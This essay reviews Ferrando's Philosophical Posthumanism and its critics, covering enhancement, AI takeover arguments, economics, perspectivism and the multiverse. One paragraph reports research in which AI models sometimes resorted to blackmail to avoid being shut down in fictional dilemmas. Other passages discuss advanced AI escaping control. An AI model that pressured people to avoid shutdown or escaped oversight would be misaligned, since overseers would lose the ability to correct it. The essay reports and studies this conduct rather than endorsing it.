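The opposite mistake is to worship machines. In 2017 Saudi Arabia granted citizenship to a robot called Sophia, and media around the world covered it. Critics pointed out that many people living there had no comparable rights. The following year Colombia's Supreme Court recognised the Amazon rainforest as a legal subject with rights, after twenty-five people aged between seven and twenty-six had sued over their own rights to life, food and water. That ruling got very little attention. Ferrando takes the contrast as a sign that people, having moved from a God-centred to a human-centred picture of the world, are now moving to a machine-centred one, which keeps the hierarchy and changes only who is at the top. Against this, Ferrando cites the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould's view that evolution tends towards variety rather than complexity. If Gould is right, evolution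 is not a ladder on which robots could succeed us.

### Gene editing and brain implants

Ferrando applies the same caution to changing humans. LaGrandeur (2021), in *The Ethics of Human Enhancement and Ferrando's Philosophical Posthumanism*, discusses the book's three chapters on bioethics and enhancement, whose main example is using CRISPR on human embryos to raise intelligence. Ferrando warns that societies may discriminate against people on genetic grounds, that parents and doctors may mistake their own culture's values for universal ones, and that scientists do not yet know how genes affect one another. But Ferrando also sees risks in refusing all such research, because it might help humans meet threats to their survival. Ferrando therefore wants "a safe path to bridge" precaution and proactivity, which means pressing ahead with research that could do good.

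Few people would disagree with that, but they do disagree about how much safety evidence researchers need before they edit an embryo, and about who gets to decide.

LaGrandeur extends Ferrando's caution to implants that connect the brain to a computer. His main example is Neuralink, which Elon Musk co-founded in 2016, partly so that humans could keep up with AI. Implants raise familiar worries about safety, consent, privacy and who can afford them. LaGrandeur adds that if some people get implants to compete with machines, they will also outcompete their colleagues, who may then feel coerced into getting them too.

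LaGrandeur takes his most troubling evidence from medicine. Doctors use electrical stimulation deep in the brain to treat depression and obsessive-compulsive disorder, and researchers have considered letting an AI system control it. Such a system would determine what the patient is allowed to feel. One patient who had received stimulation for depression wondered "how much is YOU anymore" and reported feeling artificial. LaGrandeur concludes that we must protect "the crucial parts of our ordinary humanity", and proposes international rules like those for nuclear and chemical weapons.

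LaGrandeur presents this as agreement with Ferrando, but the phrase "ordinary humanity" is hard to reconcile with the book. Ferrando denies that humans have a fixed essence or a sharp border with their tools, so she needs another way to explain what the patient had lost. She might appeal to control over one's own life, but that is a rather humanist value.

### The argument on page 113

Ferrando's most striking claim about AI is a single sentence, which Thomas quotes from page 113. Ferrando claims there that a society which puts all three elements of the definition into practice will keep advanced AI from "dualizing" and so, in time, from treating humans as inferior. Spelled out, the argument seems to be this:

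1. Societies now divide beings into ranked pairs and treat those on the lower side worse.
2. Advanced AI learns how to treat others from the society that makes it.
3. An AI that had learned to rank beings could place itself above humans and treat them accordingly.
4. A society that had given up ranked pairs would not pass the habit on.
5. In such a society, therefore, advanced AI would not discriminate against humans.

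The argument depends on the premise about learning, and there is some evidence for a modest version of it. In the 2021 reply, Ferrando describes the case of Robert Julian-Borchak Williams, a black man whom Detroit police wrongly arrested in 2020 after a facial recognition system misidentified him. Ferrando blames the mostly white and male group that develops these systems. The newspaper report Ferrando quotes gives a partly different reason, a lack of diversity in the images underlying the databases. Under either explanation, the system reproduced an existing inequality among people.

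But "prevent" is justified only if AI gets its conduct entirely from social practice. A system might instead harm people without ranking them below itself, because its designers gave it a badly chosen goal and people stood in the way. Developers also train AI on writing from the past, so in a reformed society, AI would still learn from centuries of texts containing ranked pairs. The argument does support the weaker conclusion that a less hierarchical society would remove one source of bad conduct in AI.

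Thomas says that the idea "borders on the simplistic". He takes Ferrando to be proposing to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by denying any difference between AI and sentient thought (the thought of a being that can feel). Ferrando does not quite say this on page 113, since people can treat machines without contempt and still believe that machines feel nothing. Thomas's criticism better fits another sentence he quotes, in which Ferrando says that posthumanism challenges "sentiocentrism", the view that moral concern belongs to beings that can feel.

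Thomas sees a danger of "disastrous ethical consequences" here. If sentience does not matter, it is hard to explain why deleting a program differs from killing an animal, or why a rescuer should save a child before a robot. Ferrando offers the assurance that machines gain no new primacy over humans or animals, but this does not give the rescuer a reason to put the child first.

### "AI has already taken over"

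Ferrando approaches the subject differently in later writings, telling LaGrandeur in the 2021 reply that AI "has already taken over". The essay "Who is Afraid of Artificial Intelligence?" develops the point. It appeared in *HumaniTies and Artificial Intelligence* (Grunert, Craglia and colleagues, 2022), a European Commission volume, and later in Russian as *Кто боится искусственного интеллекта?* (2025).

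Ferrando sees the takeover in people's dependence on technology and in the collection of their data. Food supplies rely on AI, and many people could not survive without electricity and machines. A 2021 cyberattack that shut down the Colonial Pipeline in the United States showed how fragile such dependence can be. Companies also collect information about people and sell it, usually without their knowledge. In the reply, Ferrando connects this trade with Heidegger's standing-reserve, as land first became raw material and now cells, genes and personal lives become data. Ferrando attributes the threat to human greed and, following the economist Shoshana Zuboff, to the monopoly power of large technology companies, rather than to "an evil super-intelligent disembodied cybernetic power".

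Ferrando makes two arguments against the usual story of humans losing control to machines. The first is that the "we" who might lose control never included everyone, and people whom racism and sexism kept from power have no such power to lose. The second is that the fear is self-fulfilling. Musk worries that AI will treat humans like house pets, so he builds implants that would let people merge with it, which gives private companies access to people's brain activity. Ferrando accepts that such devices can help patients and agrees with Musk that superintelligence needs a regulator, but she thinks fear should never be the motive for adopting a technology.

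The argument about data and the brain is persuasive. The one about the crown is less so, because people with little power can still lose their lives or livelihoods and would probably suffer first if advanced AI escaped control. Ferrando also changes the meaning of "takeover". Corporate monopoly and a hostile superintelligence are separate dangers, and a greedy company under weak supervision might be just the kind of developer to build a system that nobody can control.

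The essay also makes Thomas's worry about sentience harder to answer. At the end, Ferrando writes that awareness is "the mark of existence" and that technology is therefore already aware. If everything that exists is aware, awareness does not distinguish beings that suffer from those that do not.

Later research allows a comparison that the book does not make. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports work at the AI company Anthropic on models that had sometimes behaved harmfully in fictional ethical dilemmas, for example by resorting to blackmail to avoid being shut down. Training a model to give people ethical advice improved its own conduct, as did training it on stories about AIs that behave well. This supports the premise that AI picks up conduct from what people give it to learn. But the improvement came from training that the developer had chosen, not from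 a change in society, and the researchers were not studying ranked pairs. The blackmail also counts against tracing the danger to human intentions alone, since the developers had hardly intended it.

### The missing economics

If greed and monopoly are the real threat, the book needs an account of the economy in which they operate. Imanaka, who works on business ethics, complains that it hardly has one. She grants that Ferrando is sympathetic to critics of capitalism and discusses the corporations that profit from genetic engineering, but objects that the book never analyzes capitalism itself.

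Ferrando observes that current computers harm their users' health, and imagines versions that would be better for bodies and for the environment. Imanaka replies that such machines are rare or don't exist because they "don't easily advance the profit motive". She then asks whether companies could develop eco-technology through the market or whether governments would have to regulate and subsidise it. She also applies her point about profit to the book's history of exclusion. Slavery and the seizure of land made people rich, she argues, and those who profited needed a theory that their victims were less than human. This would explain why the powerful kept excluding the groups they did from the category of the human, which Ferrando's account of "humanizing" largely leaves open.

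Ferrando notes that "economy" and "ecology" both come from the Greek *oikos*, or home, and argues that economic accounts should therefore cover the whole planet. In this view, gross domestic product should include human and nonhuman well-being and ecological balance as well as the value of goods and services. Ferrando also mentions economists who call for "degrowth", a planned move away from ever-rising consumption, and suggests measuring wealth by the quality of life in one's community, because monetary wealth has no upper limit.

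This gives posthumanism an economic ideal, and Ferrando names big technology companies more directly in the reply than in the passages Imanaka quotes from the book. Ferrando does not say whether markets can produce eco-technology or what governments should do about the monopolies, but calls instead for "economic awareness". Imanaka's example of the computer suggests that awareness will not be enough, since a company can know that its product harms people and still have no financial reason to change it.

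## Perspectivism, the multiverse and the book's method

Questions about robots, embryos and markets depend partly on whose account of the world counts, which is the subject of the book's last five chapters.

### Knowledge from a standpoint

The argument begins with a 1959 study in which Jerome Lettvin, Humberto Maturana and two colleagues reported that a frog recognises food only by its size and movement, and will starve among edible insects that keep still. The frog's eye sends the brain information already sorted, rather than a neutral picture. Maturana later worked with Francisco Varela on "autopoiesis", the theory that living things continually produce themselves and, in doing so, bring forth the world they experience. In the dissertation, Ferrando declines to define life this way, because the theory understates how much an organism depends on its environment, but accepts its implication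 that humans, like frogs, know the world through the senses and brain of one species.

Some readers call Maturana and Varela relativists. Ferrando prefers perspectivism, the view that all knowledge is held from some standpoint and none is absolutely objective. "Relative" only makes sense by contrast with "absolute", so a relativist still accepts the opposition between the two. Relativists also face the familiar objection that "there is no absolute truth" is itself an absolute truth. Nietzsche wrote in *On the Genealogy of Morals* (1887) that there is only "perspective seeing", and that the more eyes we use on a thing, the more complete our "objectivity" will be. Ferrando adds that the eyes need not be human, and extends the idea to inorganic things and social groups. Perspectivism doesn't quite escape the objection to relativism, since "all knowledge comes from a standpoint" is also a universal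 claim.

Banerji notes that the chapter on perspectivism also cites a much older source, the Jain doctrine of *anekāntavāda*. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Manifoldness, Jaina theory of* (1998) translates the term as "not-one-sided doctrine" and traces it to the emphasis on nonviolence in the teaching of Mahāvīra, the ancient Indian teacher whom Jains revere. Banerji connects the doctrine with compassion for all beings, each of which has its own kind of knowledge because it has its own body and way of life. This gives perspectivism an ethical motive that is hard to find in Nietzsche, who thought that every drive wants to force its perspective on the others. But Jains also hold that perfected beings know the whole truth, which Nietzsche would have denied.

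Ferrando defines a fact as "the integrated landscape of all the material perspectives" on a particular point (p. 150, quoted in Thomas). The fact of an oil spill would then include how it affects gulls and fishermen as well as what a chemist measures. This is a good corrective to accounts that include only the chemist's measurements, but nobody can take up every perspective, and the definition gives no way to resolve conflicts between them. In the dissertation, Ferrando objects to the frog researchers' suggestion that human vision gives a more accurate copy of the scene. But the human is right about whether there is food in front of the frog, and the frog's mistake about this is fatal.

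Ferrando treats some views as better than others. In the 2021 reply to commentators, Ferrando dismisses climate change denial and urges readers to realise "what is really happening". A perspectivist can consistently take this position, but needs a way to discount some perspectives as well as a reason to add more.

### What matter is

If all knowledge comes from a body, it makes sense to ask what bodies are. The physicist and philosopher Karen Barad complained in 2003 that feminist theorists had given importance to language, discourse and culture, and that matter was the only thing that no longer seemed important. Barad's alternative, "agential realism", holds that separate things, including humans, emerge from "intra-actions", relations that produce the parties to them. We usually suppose the reverse, that things exist first and then enter into relations. Ferrando builds on Barad's account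 more than on any other new materialist theory.

One reservation is that Barad has to use words to reject "representationalism", which treats words and things as separate and then asks how they correspond. Kilbourn develops the point and concludes that Barad's theory remains a discourse, as Butler's was, and that posthumanists cannot escape *logos*, the Greek term for both speech and reason. This limit applies to every theory and gives no particular reason to think that Barad's is false.

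Ferrando has more serious doubts about other new materialists. Diana Coole and Samantha Frost write that materiality is always more than "mere" matter because it has an extra force or vitality. Ferrando replies that this brings back a hierarchy by ranking lively materiality above plain matter. Bennett ends *Vibrant Matter* (2010) with a "Nicene Creed" for vital materialists, modelled on the Christian statement of belief. Ferrando finds the God of Abraham in its "one matter-energy, the maker of things seen and unseen", and original sin in its confession of human mastery. Vitalism also relies on the idea of life, which Ferrando has already argued is a human notion with uncertain borders.

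Object-oriented ontologists avoid that problem by giving all things equal status. Corrigan reports that Ferrando shares their "post-anthropocentric sensitivity" but thinks they still assume a "neutral and generalized human subject". Her objection follows from the first part of the book's definition, because a philosopher who gives humans and objects equal status may still ignore the differences among humans.

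Ferrando also uses quantum physics to support Barad's relational view, but this argument is less secure, because quantum physics is compatible with that view without establishing it. In the dissertation, Ferrando equates the "observer effect" with the "measurement problem" and concludes that physics no longer allows any strict division between subject and object. But the observer effect is the disturbance that a measurement causes, while the measurement problem is the question of why a measurement gives one definite result when the equations describe several possibilities. On most accounts, neither requires a conscious subject, since a detector can make a measurement in an empty room.

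### Other universes

Astronomers first placed the Earth at the centre of the cosmos, then the sun, and later found that our galaxy is one of many. Ferrando sees the multiverse as the next step and, in a phrase Corrigan quotes, the "ultimate decentralization of the human". The dissertation sorts the scientific versions of the multiverse into four levels, following the cosmologist Max Tegmark, and criticises physicists for imagining them in human-centred ways.

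| Tegmark's level | What the other universes are | Ferrando's main complaint |
|---|---|---|
| I | Regions of our own space too distant for us to see | Scientists fill them with copies of ourselves |
| II | Separate "bubbles" of space, each with its own Big Bang | Nobody could ever reach them |
| III | Branches in which every possible quantum outcome happens | Too many worlds, and more copies |
| IV | Every mathematical structure, existing as a universe with its own laws | Too many worlds, and more copies |

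Ferrando asks why scientists are so interested in people with our names and memories, out of everything that might exist elsewhere, and cites Freud's remark that the double was an insurance against the destruction of the ego. Manzocco, in *Philosophical Posthumanism by Francesca Ferrando*, highlights this use of posthumanism to check whether we project our own prejudices onto other universes. The question is a fair one about how people write on the subject, but it is weaker as a criticism of the physics, because Tegmark's copies follow from his assumptions. If space is infinite and matter is spread evenly enough, every arrangement of particles occurs again somewhere, whether or not it makes up a person.

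Tegmark had anticipated the complaint about numbers, which he called "the wastefulness worry". He asked what nature would be wasting, since even a Level I multiverse contains infinite space and matter. Ferrando answers that this treats nature as external and endlessly supplied, as rich societies do while using up the Earth. But supposing that a universe exists does not consume it, and an idea can be true even if it resembles capitalist overproduction.

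Tegmark had a second argument, which Ferrando quotes but does not answer. He thought the real worry was about simplicity, and that a whole collection is often simpler than one of its members. For example, a short rule generates all the whole numbers, while a single very long number may take pages to write.

#### Possible worlds in philosophy

Philosophers discussed the possibility of other worlds long before physicists did. Medieval thinkers such as al-Ghazali, Averroes and Duns Scotus wrote about possible worlds, and in 1710 Leibniz claimed that ours is the best of them. William James coined the word "multiverse" in the 1890s, though he used it to describe nature as morally indifferent. In *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986), David Lewis argued that every way a world could be is a way some world really is. His worlds are not connected in space or time, and none affects another.

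Unlike Lewis, Ferrando holds that there may be an indefinite number of worlds without every possible world existing, and that the worlds should be materially related. Ferrando defends the first claim by arguing that "possible" really means "possible for humans to postulate", which would make the other worlds products of the human mind. But Lewis meant every way a world could be, whether or not anyone can imagine it. The thought experiment develops the second claim, which is a real alternative to Lewis's theory.

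#### The posthuman multiverse

String theorists propose that the smallest parts of matter are vibrating strings, and that different vibrations produce different particles. Ferrando imagines that the same strings could also produce different universes at once. Each universe would keep its identity through its own vibration, like a station on a radio. The matter in a reader's body would therefore also form part of other universes here and now. None of them would contain another version of the reader, because the reader would exist only in this combination of matter and vibration.

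Ferrando describes these universes as "generative nets of material possibilities" (p. 178, quoted in Talovic). The model is the rhizome, an underground stem that spreads without a centre, which Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari used as an image for connections without a hierarchy. Ferrando departs from them by allowing the network some structure, as long as that structure keeps changing. A self is one node in the network and depends on countless others for what it is. What people eat, how they behave and whom they relate to all help to make the network, so Ferrando thinks ethics cannot be separated from the study of what exists.

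Ferrando calls the result both a "monistic pluralism" and a "pluralistic monism", meaning that reality is both one and many and that neither comes first. Muñoz Oñate (2022), reviewing the book in the Chilean journal *Ethika+*, observes that a phrase joining two terms still looks dualist, though he allows that it may prepare the way for something better.

It is harder to say whether any of this depends on string theory, because Ferrando offers the idea both as a "thought experiment" that might enlarge our sense of self and as a "material hypothesis" about the actual multiverse. The thought experiment can work even if there is only one universe, since readers are imagining a self with no firm boundary and noticing how much of their usual picture of the self they can give up.

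The material hypothesis needs evidence, and Ferrando acknowledges in a footnote that string theory has no experimental support. Even if string theory is true, it does not imply this multiverse. Different string vibrations produce different particles within a universe, while the theory's many universes come mainly from different ways of arranging its extra spatial dimensions. Ferrando appeals to relativity, arguing that because time is a dimension of spacetime, a string could show its different properties "simultaneously". But treating time as a dimension does not make different moments simultaneous.

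Reviewers disagree about how much this matters. Steinbuch welcomes the thought experiment as an imaginative extension of posthumanism, and Manzocco calls the multiverse "fascinating and controversial". Wirtz finds the cosmology "highly speculative". Thomas sees a conflict with the chapter on perspectivism. Ferrando denies there that any standpoint is absolutely objective, but she now seems to treat physics as revealing that everything is related and that we therefore owe compassion to others, a claim he calls "quasi-transcendent". He also suspects that she uses the size of the multiverse to produce a feeling of the sublime, a device that humanists and transhumanists have used to glorify human reason.

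Ferrando could avoid the conflict by treating physics as one more human perspective, but then physics could not give ethics a special foundation. Sharing matter with beings in other universes also does not establish how anyone should treat them. The argument about dependence is stronger in the chapters on the Anthropocene, where it is based on the need for food and oxygen.

### Mediation and its critics

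The openness that leads Ferrando to discuss both frogs and strings is also part of the book's method. Ferrando does not declare Man dead, and also does not want a "symbolic killing followed by a redemption", in words Kilbourn quotes. The book therefore treats humanism and transhumanism as contributors to the idea of the human.

Thomas finds this too passive for a book about slavery, genocide and environmental disaster, and thinks a last chapter called "Concluding Celebration" is out of place. Mediation works best between theories that are each partly right. It has little to offer a slave and a slaveholder, and Ferrando does not seek a middle position there. She is not always mild towards theories either, and warns that transhumanist thinking could "generate, sustain and justify social inequalities".

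Thomas also calls Ferrando partisan. He accepts that the book engages with posthumanism's difficulties, but thinks that Ferrando's commitment hinders criticism of them and leaves them unresolved. The book's handling of the measurement of truth, and of the difference between sentient and other beings, supports his criticism. Mikoś (2021), in *The Evolution Within Human*, is more favourable, describing the survey as "not entirely bias-free" but pluralist.

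Mikoś points out two omissions, anarchist transhumanism and xenofeminism, that matter more than she suggests. Anarchist transhumanists want to enhance humans and abolish hierarchy and capitalism. Xenofeminists treat reason as a means of women's emancipation and say, "If nature is unjust, change nature!" Both groups combine confidence in reason and technology with radical criticism of who has held power, two things that Ferrando's family tree tends to keep apart. If this combination is workable, having roots in the Enlightenment is less of a problem than the book implies.

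Ferrando's book classifies so much that it looks at first like the work of a neutral archivist, and Muñoz Oñate begins his review by wondering what problem it addresses. He decides that the immediate problem is the vagueness of "posthumanism", and that the deeper aim is to prepare readers to dismantle the divisions used to exclude migrants, disabled people, other species and the Earth. This reading is persuasive and explains why the book keeps returning to definitions. It also sets a higher standard for the book, because describing the divisions clearly does not by itself weaken them.

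### Religion, yoga and the turn to practice

Wirtz suspects that the deeper aim is religious. He describes posthumanism as having a cosmology, a promise of a better life and a call to convert from a dark humanist past. He compares mediation to the Buddhist middle way and gently mocks a paradise in which everyone resonates with the strings of the multiverse. Ferrando replies that posthumanism is not a religion because "it is not based on any faith" and nobody should accept any part of it as an absolute.

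That answers a charge of dogmatism, but Wirtz had described a resemblance in form, and people can undergo something like a conversion without a creed. The book has a better answer in a passage Banerji quotes, which distinguishes religion, with its dogmas and the hierarchies that preserve them, from spirituality, a tendency to conceive of existence more broadly than individuals ordinarily perceive it. By this definition Ferrando's posthumanism is spiritual, as the reply's closing words, "Infinite Gratitude to Existence", suggest. Ferrando's complaint about Bennett's creed then looks a little harsh. Kilbourn notices a related gap in the book, which gives much more attention to contemporary spiritualities than to the question of God.

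Ferrando acknowledges in the opening chapter that most of the book's philosophy is Western, and calls it one part of a "choral process" of tracing posthumanism around the world. The chapter cites a lion-headed figurine from Germany, about 32,000 years old, as evidence that people imagined hybrid beings long before postmodernism. Banerji wants Ferrando to go further beyond Western philosophy, and recommends yoga. The book already uses Foucault's phrase "technologies of the self" for practices people use to deliberately shape who they are. Banerji argues that yoga has been such a practice since at least the fifth century BCE, when the Katha Upanishad, a Hindu scripture, described "yoking" a person's different faculties to reach a new state of being. Indian nationalists later used physical yoga to build strength and confidence under British rule.

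This would change how the book uses Indian thought as well as which sources it cites. In the chapter on perspectivism, Ferrando uses a Jain doctrine to support a position she develops mainly through Nietzsche, whereas Banerji wants Indian traditions to supply a discipline that people can follow. But some forms of yoga aim at union with a transcendent reality, and a posthumanist would have to decide whether to accept that aim or borrow only the exercises.

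In the reply, Ferrando welcomes yoga and Buddhist meditation as ways of being fully present. After the episode with the rats, Ferrando says that posthumanist theory "is splendid, but is not enough". It should be followed by "the art of posthuman existence", in which each person finds an original way to live out the three parts of the definition. Ferrando's next book took up the phrase. Wikipedia's article on Ferrando lists it as *The Art of Being Posthuman*, which Polity published in 2024. Its subtitle is a question about who we are in the twenty-first century, similar to the "Who are we?" in the first lines of the reply.

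The comparison with art suits a perspectivist because it allows for many ways of living. "My ways are not necessarily going to be your ways," Ferrando writes. This is reasonable advice for meditation but less helpful for pollution, because one person's way of living then affects everybody else's.
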